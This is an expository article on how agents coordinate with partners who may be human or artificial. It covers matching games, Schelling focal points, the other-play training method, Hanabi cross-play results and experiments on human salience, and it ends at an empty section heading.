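# Ignoring labels or using focal points when partners may be human or artificial

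## Matching problems, labels and focal points

In a matching problem, two parties who cannot talk to each other choose from the same set of options and gain only if they choose the same one. Two friends who lose each other in a city face this problem, as do two drivers who meet on a narrow lane. The partner is often a stranger. Software agents now work with people and with each other, and an agent cannot always tell in advance whether its partner will be a person or a machine. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search and rescue operation. A human commander, autonomous drones and planning software built on language models may all have to converge on one place, such as the last known location of a missing person, under time pressure and with incomplete information.

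An agent whose partner may be human or artificial has two main policies to choose from. It can ignore features of the options that don't affect the payoff, such as their names, colours or order on a list, which helps it coordinate with other agents that do the same. Or it can pick the option people tend to find obvious, which helps if the partner is a person. The two policies often lead to different options, so the agent can't always follow both.

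### The pure matching game

In the simplest case, two players each pick one of n options without seeing the other's pick. Both receive 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical paper on personal habits, uses the two-option version as its basic coordination problem. In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) allow any finite number of initially indistinguishable options and work out how players can match as soon as possible over repeated attempts.

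Game theory starts from Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If both players pick option 3, a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. If one picks 3 and the other 7, either could get 1 instead of 0 by switching to the other's option, so that pair is not an equilibrium. The pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, are therefore exactly the n matching pairs. Each pays 1 to both players, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one pair to another.

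Randomising is also an equilibrium, but a poor one. If the partner picks each of the n options with probability 1/n, any pick matches with probability 1/n. Aharon and colleagues give the example of choosing a whole number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, so two players who choose at random succeed one time in a hundred.

### Ten levers

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, a 2020 paper from Facebook's AI research group, Hu, Lerer and colleagues turned the matching game into a small test for artificial agents. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They receive 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise, so pulling at random scores 1/10 = 0.1 on average. In a second version, matching on one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points, while matching on any of the other nine is still worth 1.

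The second version is far easier in practice, even though one prize is slightly smaller. Two players who spread their choices evenly over the nine full-value levers match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average, while two who both pull the lever with the smaller prize earn 0.9 every time.

The reason lies in what sets the levers apart. A label is a feature of an option that does not affect payoffs, for instance a lever's name, colour or position in the row. A symmetry is a relabelling of the task that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. For the levers this is easy to write down. Let R(a, b) be the payoff when one player pulls lever a and the other pulls lever b. A reshuffling φ of the levers is a symmetry if

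R(φ(a), φ(b)) = R(a, b) for every pair of levers a and b.

In the first version, all 10! = 3,628,800 reshufflings pass this test, including the one that moves nothing. In the second version, only the 9! = 362,880 that leave the 0.9 lever in place pass. The 0.9 lever is a distinguished option because its payoff differs from the others, so no symmetry can swap it with another lever.

An invariant policy gives equal probability to options that a symmetry can swap. With ten equal levers, any lever can be swapped with any other, so the policy must pull each with probability 1/10. If one of the ten has a lower reward of 0.9, the policy can pull that lever with any probability but must split the remainder equally among the other nine. Agents trained with other-play, the training algorithm that Hu and colleagues propose, pull the 0.9 lever every time.

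The same idea applies to tasks with many steps, where a symmetry may have to rearrange situations and observations as well as actions. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the exact centre. Mirroring the room leaves the task unchanged, provided that the robot's "up" and "down" moves, or its "left" and "right" moves, are also swapped.

All of this assumes that the two players have no labels in common. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalize this assumption by giving each player a private set of names. Two descriptions count as the same task if a one-to-one translation between them preserves every probability and every reward. Since one player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 8, the players can't reliably coordinate by planning to pull "lever 3", but they can plan to pull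 the lever that pays 0.9, because translation doesn't change the rewards.

### Focal points

People, however, usually share names for the options and much other background. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) reports trying matching puzzles on a group of respondents. In one puzzle, each person names heads or tails and wins if their partner names the same. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. The agreement rate, which is the probability that two independently drawn players give the same answer, is about 75% for that group, compared with 50% for two people who toss coins.

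In Schelling's best-known puzzle, two people must meet in New York City on a known date, but they have not arranged a place or time and cannot contact each other. Any place and time would work if both chose it. More than half of the respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. The sample was small, and Schelling called it unscientific, but the results are hard to attribute to chance. When he asked people to tick one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 out of 41 ticked the upper left one, compared with the two or three expected if they had chosen at random.

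His explanation starts from a regress. Predicting where the partner will go does not help, because the partner will go wherever he or she predicts the first player will go, and so on without end. The regress stops only when both notice some clue in the situation and each expects the other to act on it. Such a clue makes an option a focal point, which people converge on without communicating because it is salient to them all. Salience here means the degree to which an option stands out to a given kind of partner. Aharon and colleagues represent it as a score that each player gives each equilibrium, and the focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. Two players can count on meeting there only if they both score the same option highest and break ties the same way.

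Focal points can depend heavily on who the partners are. Schelling put the New York question to respondents in New Haven, many of them students at Yale. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview with Steelman (2005), he attributed their answer, Grand Central, to the dating habits of the 1950s. Most students in New England attended single-sex colleges, couples met in New York, and their trains all ended at Grand Central. Students he asked decades later almost never gave that answer. The city's geography and the rewards for meeting were much the same, but the population had changed, and so had the focal point. An artificial partner may not belong to either population, since its training may have given it a different sense of what stands out.

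Schelling also noticed that an option is easier to coordinate on when it is the only one of its kind. On a map with a single house and many crossroads, the eleven respondents who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. The 0.9 lever is also one of a kind, but its payoff sets it apart, and that payoff is part of the task and the same for any partner. The house differs from the crossroads only in its label. Two parachutists who have to find each other would gain just as much by meeting at a crossroads, and a partner to whom the drawing of a house means nothing has no reason to choose the house. Treutlein and colleagues make the same distinction. Schelling's players use outside information about the options, while their own players may use only the abstract structure of the problem.

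### Conventions, self-play and strangers

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partner follows it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it, as in Britain, but a driver cannot expect one country's habit to work in the other.

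Artificial agents readily acquire their own conventions because developers usually train them through self-play, which means training or testing an agent with a copy of itself. This method has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In two-player games like these, where one side wins what the other loses, it makes no difference which of several equilibria the training reaches, because a strategy from one still works against a strategy from another. Cooperative tasks lack this property. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that approach each other and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots that train together settle on a side by chance and then pass each other smoothly, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet.

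*Convention for One* describes a human counterpart, arguing that a single person can have conventions with her past and future selves. A woman who takes a pill during the night tips the bottle over so that she will know in the morning that she has taken it. The signal works perfectly between her earlier and later selves, but a visitor who saw the bottle would learn nothing from it.

Self-play cannot reveal a private code like this, because the agent's copy always uses the same code. Researchers therefore also use cross-play, which tests an agent with partners trained or generated separately. When Hu and colleagues ran the second lever game with 30 different random starting points, agents from ordinary self-play earned the full 1 point with their own training partner but failed with agents from other runs. These failures are expected, because each run settles on one of nine equal levers, and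 two runs settle on the same one only about one time in nine.

The broader aim is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without joint training or prior communication. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with firms whose self-driving cars must deal with each other in novel traffic. The firms may agree on a general method for training their cars, but they cannot coordinate the resulting driving policies. This setting makes the strong assumption that the partner's designers also prepared it to meet strangers.

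The assumption about partners is a strong one, because changing it changes the best choice even when the levers and payoffs stay the same. Treutlein and colleagues consider an agent optimised to play with a crowd of self-play agents. That agent should spread its choices over the nine levers that pay 1, for an expected payoff of 0.11. No self-play agent ever pulls the lever that pays 0.9, so choosing it would earn nothing. Among partners built for zero-shot coordination, the 0.9 lever is the best choice.

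### Hanabi

Lever games are convenient for derivations, but researchers also wanted a game that people play. Much of the work uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for artificial agents, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses it to study how agents play with people.

Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each rising from 1 to 5. Everyone sees the other players' cards but not their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand and uses up one of eight shared information tokens. A discard restores a token. Playing a card succeeds if the card comes next on its colour's stack; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. After a play or a discard,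 the player draws a new card. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. Each card on a stack scores a point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but Hu and colleagues let it keep the points it had, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

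Each colour has the same ten cards: three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The rules for stacking and hinting are also the same for all five colours. Swapping red and blue throughout the deck, the hints and the stacks therefore leaves the game unchanged, so swapping colours is a symmetry, and there are 5! = 120 ways to arrange them. Ranks can't be swapped this way, because a 1 must be played before a 2 and the deck holds three 1s of each colour but only one 5.

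An invariant policy can give "this is a 1" a special meaning, but any meaning it gives to "this is blue" must apply equally to "this is red". Self-play does not impose this limit. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted one particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while a separately trained partner took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

Let p, the partner mix, be the probability that an agent's next partner is a person rather than an artificial agent. The agent's designer needs to know which policy earns the most at each value of p, and how much the agent loses in practice by ignoring labels. This loss, the price of invariance, is the best expected payoff of any policy minus the best expected payoff of an invariant policy at the same p. It depends on how reliably people agree on labels and on whether machines respond to the same ones.

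## What a policy that ignores labels gains and guarantees

Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, is the best-known way to produce an invariant policy. It is ordinary self-play, except that it shuffles the training partner's labels.

### From self-play to other-play

Write J(π₁, π₂) for the expected payoff when one player follows policy π₁ and the other follows π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

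J(π₁, π₂).

In the game with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, nine pairs tie for the highest score, one for each lever worth 1. A pair that always pulls the 0.9 lever scores lower.

Other-play renames the options of the second player. Let Φ be the set of all symmetries of the task, and let φ(π₂) be the policy π₂ after the symmetry φ has renamed its options. If π₂ always pulls lever 3, and φ moves lever 3 to lever 8, then φ(π₂) always pulls lever 8. Other-play looks for the pair that maximises

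the average over all φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

with equal weight on every symmetry.

A pair that always pulls lever 3 earns 1 in self-play. Under other-play, the renaming makes the partner equally likely to pull each of the nine full-value levers, so the pair earns 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. A pair that always pulls the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 under both objectives, because every symmetry leaves that lever in place. If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability q and a full-value lever otherwise, their other-play score is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest at q = 1, when they always pull the 0.9 lever. Compared with a self-play agent, an other-play agent therefore earns 0.1 less with a copy of itself and about 0.79 more with a separately trained partner that used the same method.

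Hu and colleagues proved that the other-play score has a second meaning. Their proof uses two facts. Renaming both players' options by the same symmetry leaves the payoff unchanged, so J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂). And if one fixed symmetry is combined with every member of Φ in turn, the result is Φ again in a different order. Therefore

average over φ₂ of J(π₁, φ₂(π₂))
= average over φ₁ and φ₂ of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂)))
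= average over φ₁ and φ₂ of J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)).

The step to the second line applies the renaming φ₁ to both players, which doesn't change their payoff. The step to the third line replaces the combination of φ₁ and φ₂ with φ₂ alone, because both are uniformly distributed over Φ. The third line is the payoff of two players who each draw a renaming independently and at random, then follow their policy under it. So a policy's other-play score is the payoff two players get when each plays a uniform mixture of all the policy's relabelled versions.

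This matters for strangers because a designer who shares no labels with the partner's designer can't control which relabelled version of a policy the partner meets. Hu and colleagues concluded that the best such a designer can do is pick the policy whose mixture of relabelled versions scores highest. According to them, if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too.

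At the start of every episode, the training software picks a random symmetry of the game for each agent and uses it to relabel what that agent sees and does. In Hanabi, one agent's red may be the other's blue, so a private code that gives blue hints a special meaning no longer helps. Any self-play algorithm can run on the relabeled game. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the constraint into the network instead of the training, so the network's structure guarantees that it treats symmetric situations alike.

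Other-play needs a list of the symmetries, and agents can still form conventions based on any symmetry missing from it. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which used OvercookedV2, a game in which two agents cook together. In their kitchen, only one agent sees the recipe, and the listed symmetry swaps two ingredients. With the original view, which placed everything on a fixed map, their agents developed conventions based on positions in the kitchen. An earlier study had reported a cross-play score of 47 for other-play, and Benintendi and colleagues reached 116.8 after they centred each agent's view on the agent itself. The two scores come from different set-ups, so the difference only roughly measures how much such conventions lower the score.

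### What an invariant policy guarantees

Scoring well with similar partners and guaranteeing a minimum payoff against any partner are different kinds of robustness, and a policy can have one without the other.

With ten equal levers, the invariant policy pulls each lever with probability 1/10. Suppose the partner pulls lever i with probability bᵢ. The chance of a match is

b₁/10 + b₂/10 + … + b₁₀/10 = 1/10,

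whatever the partner does, because the bᵢ add up to 1. With n options the guarantee is 1/n. It holds against a person, a self-play agent or an opponent who wants the match to fail. No policy can guarantee more, since every policy gives some option a probability of at most 1/n, and the partner might always choose that option.

Always pulling the 0.9 lever guarantees no reward. It earns an average of 0.9b, where b is the probability that the partner pulls the same lever, and b is zero for a self-play partner. Choosing at random among the other nine levers earns an average of (1 − b)/9, so b only has to exceed about 0.11 for the 0.9 lever to be the better choice.

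A player who wants the best guarantee in this game must make every lever equally good for the worst-case partner. If lever i pays rᵢ and the player pulls it with probability xᵢ, a partner who always pulls lever i leaves the player with rᵢxᵢ. Setting all these products equal to some value v gives xᵢ = v/rᵢ, so the probabilities are inversely proportional to the payoffs. Since they must add up to 1,

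v = 1 / (9 × 1/1 + 1/0.9) ≈ 0.099.

The player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability 0.110 and each of the others with probability 0.099.

| Policy in the game with one 0.9 lever | Payoff with a partner using the same policy | Payoff with the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always the 0.9 lever | 0.900 | 0 |
| One of the nine full-value levers at random | 0.111 | 0 |
| All ten levers with equal probability | 0.099 | 0.090 |
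| Probabilities inversely proportional to payoffs | 0.099 | 0.099 |

All four policies are invariant, so ignoring labels does not by itself secure a good minimum. Even the best minimum is worth little here, since a player who insists on it gives up 0.9 points with a like-minded partner to guarantee 0.1.

### The Hanabi experiment of 2020

Hu and colleagues ran a harder test in Hanabi, with the 120 rearrangements of the colours as the symmetries. They used the Simplified Action Decoder, at the time the leading self-play method for the game, on its own, with other-play, with an auxiliary task, and with both. In the auxiliary task, the network predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. For each method they trained 12 models, from four network designs with three random seeds each, and paired every model with the others trained by the same method. Each pairing played 10,000 games.

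| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered self-play scores, whereas in the lever game it lowers the payoff by a tenth. It raised cross-play scores a lot, but the auxiliary task alone raised them slightly more. Hu and colleagues attribute the auxiliary task's effect to the agents acting more on what they actually know about the cards. Such an agent has less use for a private code, whether or not it can tell the colours apart. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task still raised cross-play scores by more than four points.

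The other-play agents with the simplest networks played together almost perfectly. With more complex networks, different strategies appeared and the scores fell. One model played so badly with the others that removing it raised the other-play average from 15.32 to 18.28. It used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This code treats all five colours alike, so shuffling the colours during training doesn't discourage it, but a new partner has no way of knowing it.

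### When several policies are equally good

The code for the fifth card points to a gap in the theory. Hu and colleagues assumed that a single policy maximises the other-play objective. Treutlein and colleagues showed that several policies can do so, and that they can be incompatible.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1, and after the first round each agent sees which lever the other pulled. In the first round the agents can only choose at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Under either plan, the average score is 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. But if one agent plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the pair's total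 score averages −0.5.

Renaming the levers never turns "repeat" into "switch", so other-play gives both plans the same score without testing one against the other. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, the agents learned to repeat in some runs and to switch in others. They suggested that the same cause may explain the gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play for other-play without the auxiliary task. If so, better optimisation would not close the gap.

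To find out what would close it, they defined the label-free coordination problem. Each designer trains an agent on a version of the task with randomly assigned names, and the problem is to find the learning algorithm that does best when all the designers use it. Their solution adds a tie-breaking rule to other-play. The designer trains several policies, scores each in a way that does not depend on labels, and keeps the one with the highest score. The rule could, for instance, favour "repeat" because an agent's actions are more strongly correlated under that plan. In their experiments, the score came from a neural network with random weights that all designers shared. Before scoring, the software replaced the names in each record of play with numbers in order of appearance, so the original names could not affect the score.

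Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free coordination problem, and that no designer gains by departing from it if the others use it. In two small games, the method came close to the best possible cross-play score when it had up to 32 policies to choose from.

Treutlein and colleagues were nevertheless dissatisfied with their own solution. A shared network with random weights is itself a convention, and strangers are supposed to manage without one. If designers can agree on such a network, they could presumably also agree on a list of lever names. Treutlein and colleagues also described a game in which an extra task in the last round distinguishes the two agents. Other-play uses this irrelevant difference to decide which agent should change levers after a mismatch. They would have preferred both agents to randomise, but a solution to the label-free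 problem can't do that, because randomising would score lower. They proposed that designers should be free to share high-level ideas but no seeds, parameters or code, and admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

Such ties do not affect the game with the 0.9 lever, where one policy is clearly best. With ten equal levers, every policy has an other-play score of 0.1, so the agents have no basis for preferring one under that objective. Benintendi and colleagues tested a similar game with five equal cards. Other-play agents stayed at chance even when paired with copies of themselves, although they had seven steps in which to point at cards before choosing. Agents that could also see where their partner was directing its attention, and had trained to use this, matched a stranger's choice 82% of the time.

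### Symmetries that the designer does not list

Small differences in payoffs can break an exact symmetry. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one agent, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and her partner, Bob, must guess which. Alice can signal by leaving a light off or turning it on, which earns only 0.01. She can also give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a payoff of 1. A correct guess earns 10 for a cat and 11 for a dog, and a wrong guess loses 10.

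The two best self-play policies both use the light, with "on" meaning cat in one and dog in the other. Each earns about 10.5 on average, but when Alice and Bob come from different training runs and use opposite codes, they lose about 10. Removing the barrier earns 5.5 with any sensible partner. Other-play should find that solution but can't, because cats and dogs have slightly different payoffs, so swapping them is not a symmetry. With no symmetries to apply, other-play is the same as self-play.

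Muglich and colleagues therefore use a looser standard. An expected return symmetry is a renaming of actions and observations that turns every best self-play policy into another best self-play policy. Swapping the two animals in the light code qualifies because the swapped code earns just as much on average. All ordinary symmetries qualify too. The definition considers only policies that try every action at least occasionally and choose better actions more often. Without this restriction, it would not limit what a renaming does in situations that never arise under the best play.

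An agent can learn these renamings without being given a list. It trains a set of self-play policies, searches for renamings that preserve their payoff, and then runs other-play with those renamings. In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues compared groups of five agents, all of which scored about 24 in self-play. Agents from plain self-play averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 colour symmetries and to 21.64 with 11 learned renamings. Most of the agents' incompatible conventions were evidently unrelated to colour swaps.

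In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, the looser standard raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28. Agents trained this way work together more reliably, but they cook very little. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because it still searches only for renamings of actions and observations, and none of these turns "repeat" into "switch".

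### Strong entropy regularisation

A simpler method is to increase the bonus for acting unpredictably, which does not require using symmetries. Training algorithms often include a small bonus of this kind, called entropy regularisation, to keep agents exploring. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the bonus is large enough, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy is invariant.

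Acting completely at random is the only policy that maximises the bonus on its own. A large enough bonus smooths out the competing solutions of the original task until only one resting point is left, a policy that training no longer changes. Applying a symmetry to a resting point always gives a resting point, so when there is only one, every symmetry must leave it unchanged. The proof covers an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient and stores a separate number for every situation and action. An earlier version extended the result to training with noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now state it as a conjecture.

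The resulting policy may be close to random, so after training the agent always takes its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a bonus weight of 0.01 averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a weight of 0.05, they averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, above the previous cross-play record of 24.30. Much of the incompatibility that researchers had tried to remove with specialised algorithms was due to this one training setting.

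However, the method can miss a distinguished option. Forkel and colleagues give a matching game with three options, where a match is worth 3 on two of them and 2 on the third. The best invariant policy always picks the third option and earns 2. Strong regularisation makes both players nearly random during training, so each option is about equally likely to produce a match, and the two worth 3 look better. After training, the players choose at random between those two and earn only 1.5 on average.

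The same thing happens with the levers. Against a nearly random partner, each full-value lever is worth about 0.1 and the distinguished lever about 0.09. Agents would learn to rank the distinguished lever last and spread their choices over the other nine. They would avoid private conventions, but they would earn 0.11 instead of the 0.9 available from the distinguished lever, the only one that strangers could agree on.

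Forkel and colleagues found the same weakness in a variant of the cat and dog game. Revealing the animal is the best invariant choice whether it lowers the payoff by 3 or by 8, but agents learn to do it only when the reduction is 3. When it is 8, revealing the animal would give a payoff of 2, but Alice can't rely on a nearly random Bob to guess correctly afterwards, so she ends the game for a payoff of 1. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents hardly learned to play. Strong regularisation is easy to try, but a small gap between the two scores does not show that the agents have found the best invariant policy.

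### Which machine partners invariance covers

Invariance protects best against differences between agents built by the same method. Most studies test this by changing only the random seed, which is a weak substitute for having separate developers build the agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of other-play for Yokai that differed in details like network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, and agents from the same version averaged 4.89. This is good evidence that other-play tolerates differences in code, though one team wrote all the versions and tested one underlying algorithm on one game.

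Agents trained by the same method can still coordinate poorly, as an experiment in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) shows. Other-play agents for Hanabi usually learn to signal through ranks, and they scored 22.81 with a partner that did the same. *Off-Belief Learning* also trained an other-play agent to signal through colours, by rewarding colour hints early in its training. The usual agents scored 4.05 with that partner, and only 8.55 with a bot trained to imitate human games.

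The protection doesn't cover self-play agents, since they never pull the 0.9 lever. Language models are different because they respond to labels. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), models tried to match a copy of themselves on open questions such as naming a city and succeeded 72% of the time on average.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that programs written by different language models work well together in OvercookedV2 and Yokai, and score higher than the best earlier results for separately trained agents. In Hanabi, a program written by Claude Fable scored 14.87 with a bot that follows a published set of players' conventions, although the model's instructions did not mention those conventions. An agent trained with off-belief learning, which teaches agents not to read private codes into their partners' moves,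 scored 5.19 with the same bot.

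## How far shared labels help people coordinate

With ten equal levers, an invariant agent matches a human partner one time in ten, whatever the person does. An agent that follows labels can do better only if people's choices cluster on a few levers. Experimental economists have measured such clustering for decades by asking people to match a stranger's choice of flower, colour, number or town. Clustering varies widely between questions, and people often answer differently when they are trying to match than when they are free to give any answer.

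### Picking, guessing and matching

These experiments use up to three tasks. In a picking task, people choose any option they like. In a guessing task, they try to name what someone else picked. In a matching task, two people try to give the same answer, and each knows that the other is trying too.

The agreement rate measures how strongly the answers cluster. If n people answer a question and mⱼ of them choose option j, it is

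A = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

In Schelling's coin puzzle, 36 people chose heads and six chose tails, so the chance A that two different people picked at random made the same choice is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75. In a large group, A is close to the sum of the squared shares, s₁² + s₂² + …, where sⱼ is the fraction of people who choose option j. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) multiplies A by the number of options to compare lists of different lengths. On that scale, random choice scores 1 and the coin puzzle scores about 1.5.

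Researchers distinguish three kinds of salience. An option has primary salience if people tend to choose it when they have no reason to match, as in a picking task. It has secondary salience if people expect others to choose it, as in a guessing task. It has Schelling salience if it is the only option that some obvious rule selects, so everyone who follows the rule chooses the same option. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two people who can choose the Eiffel Tower as their meeting place in Paris because it is unique, without any view about how many people would name it as their favourite spot.

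### From favourites to focal points

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared picking with matching on open questions such as "Name any flower." People could answer as they wished when picking, but when matching they aimed to give the same answer as a randomly chosen, anonymous partner in the same room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, lists the most common answers to four of the questions.

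| Question | Top answer when picking | Top answer when matching | Agreement rate when picking | Agreement rate when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose, 35.2% | Rose, 66.7% | 16% | 47% |
| Any year | 1971, 8.0% | 1990, 61.1% | 2% | 39% |
| Any colour | Blue, 38.6% | Red, 58.9% | 27% | 42% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11.4% | 1, 40.0% | 3% | 21% |

The agreement rates here are sums of the squared shares that Geurts lists. Rarer answers would raise them slightly.

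Agreement increased on all four questions when people had a reason to match, but only the rose stayed the top answer. The number 1 came fourth, at 4.5%, when people had no reason to match, but four in ten chose it when they did. It is the first positive number, and people can expect a stranger to notice that. Similarly, 1990 was presumably the current year or close to it, while the scattered picks around 1970 may have been birth years, which differ from person to person.

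These changes may have occurred because people who answered 1 wrongly believed it was a common pick (secondary salience), or because they looked for a rule that would work if their partner followed it too (Schelling salience). Picking and matching tasks alone can't separate the two explanations, so later experiments added a guessing task.

### The best reply to a human partner

An agent that knows how people's answers are distributed can match a person more often than another person would. Suppose that the ten equal levers have names, and that people only ever pull five of them, with shares of 40%, 35%, 15%, 5% and 5%. Two people then match with probability

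0.40² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.31.

An agent that imitates people by choosing each lever as often as they do also earns 0.31. An agent that always pulls the most popular lever earns 0.40, because that lever is the best reply, meaning the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the partner does. The invariant agent still earns 0.10.

The agreement rate limits how much the best reply can earn on any question. Let M be the largest share. Since no share exceeds M,

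A = s₁² + s₂² + … ≤ M(s₁ + s₂ + …) = M,

and since M² is one of the terms in A, M can't exceed the square root of A. The best reply therefore matches with a probability between A and √A.

In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, people who were trying to match agreed 31% of the time. Someone who knew how often people gave each answer, and chose the most common one, would match them between 31% and about 56% of the time. The rate would be near 31% if people divided almost evenly among about three answers, since knowing the distribution would then help little, and near 56% if a little over half gave one answer and the rest scattered over so many others that they almost never matched each other. These limits hold even though the 31% is an average over several questions, because the upper limit is the square root of the agreement rate, and an average of square roots never exceeds the square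 root of the average.

The agent needs to know what people choose when they want to match, and data on their favourites can be a poor substitute. In the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, an agent that named the most popular favourite colour, blue, would have matched 27.8% of the people who were trying to coordinate, while one that said "red" would have matched 58.9%. Relying on favourites would have matched 14.4% of people instead of 40.0% for numbers, and at most 5.6% instead of 61.1% for years.

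Small errors about the matching distribution may reduce an agent's earnings only slightly. In the lever example, an agent that mistakes the second most popular lever for the most popular earns 0.35 instead of 0.40, which is still more than a typical person earns with another person.

### Favourites or the odd one out

To predict people's choices on a new question, an agent also needs some idea of how they find a focal point. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, some people pick what stands out to them, others predict those picks and choose accordingly, and others think a step further. According to the theory of team reasoning, people ask which rule would succeed if both players followed it.

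Bardsley and colleagues tested cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues, who later gave the same tasks to language models, describe 14 multiple-choice questions for each city, with picking, guessing and matching instructions. About 50 people took part. The theories' predictions differ when one option is unlike the others but nobody's favourite. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that people trying to match will choose much as they do when guessing, whereas team reasoning can lead them to choose the odd one out.

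One Amsterdam question listed Mannheim with four capitals: Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim was chosen by 17% of people when guessing and 44% when matching. In Nottingham, where a similar list contained Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51% chose Paris when guessing and 61% when matching. Overall, the Amsterdam results supported team reasoning and the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

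The results show that an agent needs more than one rule. Naming the odd one out would have been a good policy for the Amsterdam question, but in Nottingham it would have meant naming Calais, which at most 39% of people chose. The two groups chose from different lists, so the results don't show that Dutch and English people reason differently.

Bardsley and colleagues viewed these results favourably because most people in each place had found a shared way to coordinate. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) take a less favourable view in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They asked students in San Diego to choose from two American presidents and a Chinese city, and paid them $5 if they matched their partner. The students first shuffled cards with the three names, so they could not use the order of the list to coordinate. Other students saw the same cards but had to pick the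 odd one out.

| Options | Chose the city when matching | Chose the city as the different one | Agreement rate when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% | 47% |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 74% | 94% | 58% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% | 34% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% | 33% |

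Nearly everyone could see that Shanghai was unlike Lincoln and Washington, but when students tried to choose the same option as a partner, they split almost evenly among the three and did no better than chance. When the presidents were obscure, most students chose the city. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options distract people from a difference they could otherwise use. An agent with data on this population would gain a lot from knowing the labels in the first two games, but in the last game, with Lincoln and Washington, even its best reply would succeed only 38% of the time.

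*Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017) reports that people coordinated more often on open questions than on closed lists, although having fewer options should make matching easier. Every rule the study examined would have produced more agreement on the closed lists if everyone had used it, but people tended to use different rules for the two kinds of question. An agent therefore can't safely use people's rate of agreement on open questions to estimate how often they will agree on a closed list.

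### When the players prefer different matches

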